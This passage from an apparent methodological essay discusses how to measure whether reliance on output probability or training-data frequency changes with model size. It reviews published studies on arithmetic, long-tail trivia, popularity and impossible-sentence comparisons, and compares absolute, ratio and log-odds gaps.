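If o1-preview solved every sentence that GPT-4 solved, the largest overlap their accuracies allow, then a is 0.41 for the likely sentences and 0.34 for the unlikely ones, c is zero, and the standard error of the change in the gap falls from 8.3 to 6.8 points. The 7-point change would still be about one standard error, too small to distinguish from noise. Pairing helps more when the models are closer in ability. For two models that both score 60%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results, pairing reduces the standard error by 37%, as much as testing two and a half times as many items.

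In the pooled regression, the item effect u_i accounts for the fact that all the models answer the same items. Leaving it out would treat ten models' answers to 100 sentences as 1,000 unrelated observations. A paired bootstrap is a simpler alternative. The researcher draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the models' answers to each item together, recalculates the change in the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. Dong and colleagues resampled whole situations because several of their questions shared the same situation. For the rot-13 test, each resampled unit should be a natural sentence together with the altered and shuffled versions that McCoy and colleagues made from it.

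### The number of models

More items make the estimate for each model more precise, but a claim about size also depends on how many models the study includes. Even with unlimited items, the standard error of γ_O is

SD(w) / √(Σ S_j²),

where SD(w) describes how much slopes vary between models of the same size. Take four models, each ten times as large as the last, with SD(w) = 0.008 per nat and an estimated γ_O of −0.010. The standard error is 0.0036. With only two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −0.025 to +0.005, so the slope might even be rising. Three models at each of the four sizes would narrow the interval to between −0.015 and −0.005.

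Two models leave no degrees of freedom. Any difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could come from size, training data or instruction tuning, and testing more acronyms would establish only that those two models differ. The two Mistral releases show how much models of the same size can vary, though they concern a threshold, not a slope.

Models from one family share training data and methods, so twelve models from three families carry less information than twelve unrelated ones. Dong and colleagues found a link between threshold and size within some families but not when they pooled all the models, because families differ in their typical thresholds. A pooled regression should therefore give each family its own baseline and slope and estimate γ_O from differences in size within families. The standard error then depends on the number of families as well as the number of models.

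## What studies of several model sizes have found

The clearest evidence would come from testing one family of open models, trained on the same data at several sizes, on the same ciphers with likely and unlikely answers. A limited search found no such test of Pythia, OLMo, Llama or Qwen, though one may exist. McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of output probability directly in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in a 2024 study of o1-preview, but neither study compared different sizes within a family. Musawi and Lu's test of two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 comes closest, but it was small and mixed encoding with decoding.

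Most of the indirect evidence comes from studies of how often a number or fact appears in training text. These studies vary the frequency of the input or the fact, not output probability alone, and a rare fact can have a common word as its answer. Three of them, all from 2022, compared models of several sizes. Those models are much weaker than current ones, and later work may have reached different conclusions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare material.

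### Arithmetic with frequent and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, asked three models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The models were GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, all trained on the Pile. The researchers measured how often each number occurs in the Pile. This measure describes the training data of all three models, which GPT-2's probabilities can't do. Even the rare numbers in the test occur there millions of times.

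Their "performance gap" is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the average accuracy on the least frequent tenth. It is an absolute gap, but it is based on how frequent the numbers are instead of on output probability. For arithmetic on numbers from 0 to 99, it compares the ten most frequent numbers with the ten least frequent, using each number's average accuracy over all the problems that contain it.

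With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 25.5% of multiplications right, and the gap was 69.2 points. On addition, it got 80.6% right, and the gap was 29.2 points. Razeghi and colleagues tabulated the gap only for GPT-J and plotted the accuracies of the two smaller models. They concluded that the smaller models also rely on frequent numbers, "although to a much lower extent than the larger ones".

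The accuracies behind the gap determine whether this trend holds under another measure. The tables don't list those accuracies, but they can be bounded. Let H, M and L be the accuracies on the most frequent tenth, the middle eight tenths and the least frequent tenth. Overall accuracy is roughly 0.1H + 0.8M + 0.1L. If M is at least as high as L, then L can't exceed the overall accuracy minus a tenth of the gap. For two-example multiplication, this limit is 18.6%. The same calculation works for GPT-J with no examples in the prompt, where its accuracy was much lower.

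| GPT-J on multiplication | Overall accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.6% | 13.2 | at least 11 | 1.15 | at least 2.6 |
| Two examples | 25.5% | 69.2 | at least 4.7 | 3.2 to 6.7 | at least 3.4 |

As GPT-J improved, the absolute gap grew fivefold and the error ratio rose. The accuracy ratio and the log-odds gap could have risen or fallen, because neither has an upper limit when L might be zero.

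The smaller models succeed mainly on frequent numbers, so their accuracy on rare ones is probably near zero. A model that scored 10% on frequent numbers and 0.3% on rare ones would have a gap of only 9.7 percentage points but a log-odds gap of 3.6, which is above the minimum for GPT-J. Reliance on frequency therefore grows with model size when measured in percentage points, but the published figures don't establish that it does when measured in log-odds.

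Another of their tasks, converting decades to years, shows both a floor effect and a ceiling effect in a single model. The measure here was how often the number and the word for the unit appear within five words of each other.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-J's accuracy | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 14.3 |
| 2 | 76.5% | 47.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 100.0% | 0.0 |

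The gap grows and then disappears as accuracy rises, which would also happen if sensitivity to frequency stayed constant. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model generalises on this task because it only has to append a zero. They may be right, but the zero gap at 100% accuracy can't confirm this, because any model with perfect accuracy would have no gap.

The multiplication gap could also arise because the most frequent numbers below 100 probably include 0, 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that confounders may remain. To test for memorised sums, they removed combinations of operands and answer that the model got right more than 85% of the time. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on frequency.

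The results also depend on the choice of problems. In an earlier version of *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), the second number ranged from 1 to 50 instead of 0 to 99. GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication with two examples in the prompt was 35.9% in that version, and its gap was 77.6 points. The method of counting numbers also changed between versions, so the range of the second number may not explain the whole difference in results.

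None of these results isolates the effect of output probability. When Razeghi and colleagues sorted multiplications by how often an operand and the correct answer appear near each other, the accuracy gap rose from 69.2 to 87.0 points. But that count depends on how common the operand and the answer each are, as well as how strongly they are associated. A model trained on text that often has "24" near "432" could do well on 24 × 18 even if 432 were rare.

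### Facts that appear in few documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They gave trivia questions to GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters and to BLOOM, a multilingual family with 560 million to 176 billion. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

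The count is rough. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. But counts from five text collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so the choice of collection would hardly change which facts look rare.

BLOOM's largest model correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. The gap is at least 30 points, which corresponds to an accuracy ratio of at least 2.2, an error ratio of at least 1.7 and a log-odds difference of at least 1.3. Kandpal and colleagues plotted results for the other sizes but gave few numbers. They did report that the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

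This comparison implies that the largest model almost certainly has a wider absolute gap than the smallest. If the largest model's accuracy on those very common facts is A, its gap relative to facts with about ten documents is A − 25 points, while the smallest model's gap is at most A/4. The largest model therefore has the wider gap whenever A is above 33%, and its accuracy had already passed 55% at 10,000 documents.

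The ratio of accuracy on common facts to accuracy on rare ones may still have shrunk with size. This would have happened if accuracy on the rare facts grew by a larger factor than accuracy on the common ones, which more than quadrupled. The smallest model would then need to have answered fewer than about 6% of the rare questions correctly, which is quite possible for a model with 560 million parameters whose answers had to match the correct ones exactly. The absolute gap could not be wide in the small models because their accuracy was close to zero.

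Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). They extended the line and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction, they put the number needed for competitive accuracy on such questions at 10¹⁵.

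When accuracy starts near zero, extending its trend as a straight line in percentage points can give a very different forecast from extending it as a straight line in log-odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises from 2% to 8% over BLOOM's 2.5 tenfold increases in size. Reaching 50% would take another 17.5 tenfold increases if accuracy kept gaining the same number of percentage points with each one, but about 4.2 if it kept gaining the same number of log-odds units. The forecasts of the required model size differ by a factor of more than 10¹³, even though the two curves might be hard to tell apart over the observed range.

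The evidence that fact frequency affects accuracy is stronger than the evidence about size. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It fell little on questions that had had few, but the original model had done badly on those, so accuracy could not have fallen much.

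Two further results suggest that rare facts are hard because models haven't learned them, rather than because the questions or answers are inherently difficult. People given the necessary background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo models given a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Finding an answer in a supplied passage is closer to a deterministic task than recalling it from training. If output probability strongly affected this task, and the answers to questions about rare facts were also unlikely text, accuracy should have been lower on those questions. It was higher, but the researchers think questions about rare facts are easier on average once the passage is available, which could mask an effect of output probability.

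### Questions about popular and obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. They tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families on about 14,000 questions they wrote from templates, such as "Who was the director of [film]?", and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters (16% in the paper's introduction) and 16% with 20 billion, while GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%.

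If a larger model does better on popular subjects and no better on obscure ones, the gap between them grows on every order-preserving scale. The GPT-Neo figures are consistent with that pattern, since the one-point difference between 15% and 16% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The claim by Mallen and colleagues is therefore more robust than most claims about a gap, as long as accuracy on obscure subjects stays flat as models grow.

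GPT-3's 19% is a clear improvement, so the comparison with GPT-3 should use several measures. Overall accuracy was 25% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 35% for GPT-3. Accuracy on the other 10,282 questions can be calculated by subtracting the results for the 4,000 least popular ones.

| Model | Other questions | Least popular questions | Absolute gap (points) | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
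|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 28.5% | 16% | 12.5 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 41.2% | 19% | 22.2 | 2.2 | 1.38 | 1.09 |

All four measures increase, and rounding in the published percentages is too small to reverse any of these increases. But GPT-Neo and GPT-3 come from different developers, and Mallen and colleagues put 15 examples in GPT-Neo's prompt and none in GPT-3's, so the difference between the models can't be attributed to size alone.

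Accuracy also has a floor well above zero, because some answers are easy to guess and the scoring was generous. A name often suggests a nationality, and a few colours or sports are the answers to most questions about colour or sport. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it.

If the models guess correctly at the same rate, g, on both groups of questions, then (accuracy − g)/(1 − g) gives the share of answers that the model knew. When g is 10%, the accuracy ratio still grows, from 3.1 to 3.5. At about 12%, the ratio is the same for both models. At 14%, it shrinks from 7.3 to 5.4, and the log-odds gap shrinks from 2.1 to 2.0. The true guessing rate is uncertain, and it probably differs between models and between popular and obscure subjects. A trend can therefore depend on how much of the lower score comes from guessing, even if all four measures support it.

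Mallen and colleagues also correlated the logarithm of popularity with whether each answer was right. The correlation was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for GPT-3. Such correlations shrink as accuracy approaches zero. For a weak effect with a fixed log-odds slope, they are roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is overall accuracy. Low accuracy alone would explain the fourfold difference only if the small model's overall accuracy were about 1.4%, which is implausibly low given that GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters scored 15% on the hardest questions. Guessing is a more plausible explanation, because correct guesses unrelated to popularity would weaken the correlation most in the model that has learned the fewest facts.

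Kandpal and colleagues, in contrast, describe larger models as highly beneficial for rare facts. Part of the disagreement comes from the range of sizes. Going from 6 billion to 20 billion parameters is only about half an order of magnitude, while the BLOOM models span two and a half. At a steady rate per order of magnitude, one extra point over the first range would become about five over the second. The studies also measure rarity differently. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, the number of documents mentioning the question's entity no longer correlated with accuracy. Page views of the subject may likewise be a poor guide to which of the most obscure facts appeared in a model's training data.

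### Impossible and improbable sentences

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) covers the fullest series of model sizes, although its test is the least like a cipher. The study gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. In the hardest comparison, the word that makes the event impossible is related to the rest of the sentence, while the word that makes it possible is unrelated. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" is possible, and the same sentence ending in "medication" is impossible. The model scores a point if it assigns the possible sentence the higher probability.

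Their fourth experiment tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 stages from the start to the end of training. In the hardest comparison, no model scored above the chance level of 50% at any stage. Size made little difference by the end of training, and the larger models, if anything, got worse during it. In the other English comparisons, such as "doctor" against "stamp", scores generally improved during training, and the larger models finished with the highest scores.

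Other model families gave similar results. BLOOM's three smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, did better than its 3-billion and 7-billion models on the hardest comparison, and mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the version with 13 billion.

These scores measure something different from accuracy on a deterministic task such as rot-13. They are based on the probability the model assigns to each sentence, and the model receives no ciphertext or instruction and writes nothing. In a cipher test, the researcher varies the probability of the sentence and scores the decoded answer. A low score here shows that the model assigns higher probability to sentences with related words than to sentences describing possible events, but not whether this tendency would override clear evidence about the right answer. For example, a model might assign "medication" a higher probability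 than "guest" and still decipher "guest" correctly.

The comparison uses the same categories for every model, taken from an earlier study in which human readers rated how plausible the sentences were.

Random choices would score 50%, but that isn't a floor, because a model that consistently prefers the impossible sentence can score well below it. The larger Pythia models do better on the easy comparisons and no better on the hardest one, so the gap between the easy comparisons and the hardest one grows with model size on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. A ceiling on the easy comparisons could make that growth look smaller but couldn't create it.

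The main weakness is low precision. Each English comparison has 154 pairs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a modest change with model size could go unnoticed. Scoring is also all-or-nothing, so a fall in the preference for "medication" from 3 nats to 0.1 would not change the score.

Word frequency is another confound, and it is closely related to output probability. In a regression on the English pairs for models from the first two experiments, Michaelov and colleagues found that scores were higher when the possible word was more frequent and lower when the impossible word was. Removing either frequency predictor worsened the fit more than removing any of the predictors for relatedness or typicality. The regression allowed the effect of frequency to differ between models, so comparing the estimated effects across sizes would show whether larger models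 rely less on word frequency, at least when they are given sentences without a task.
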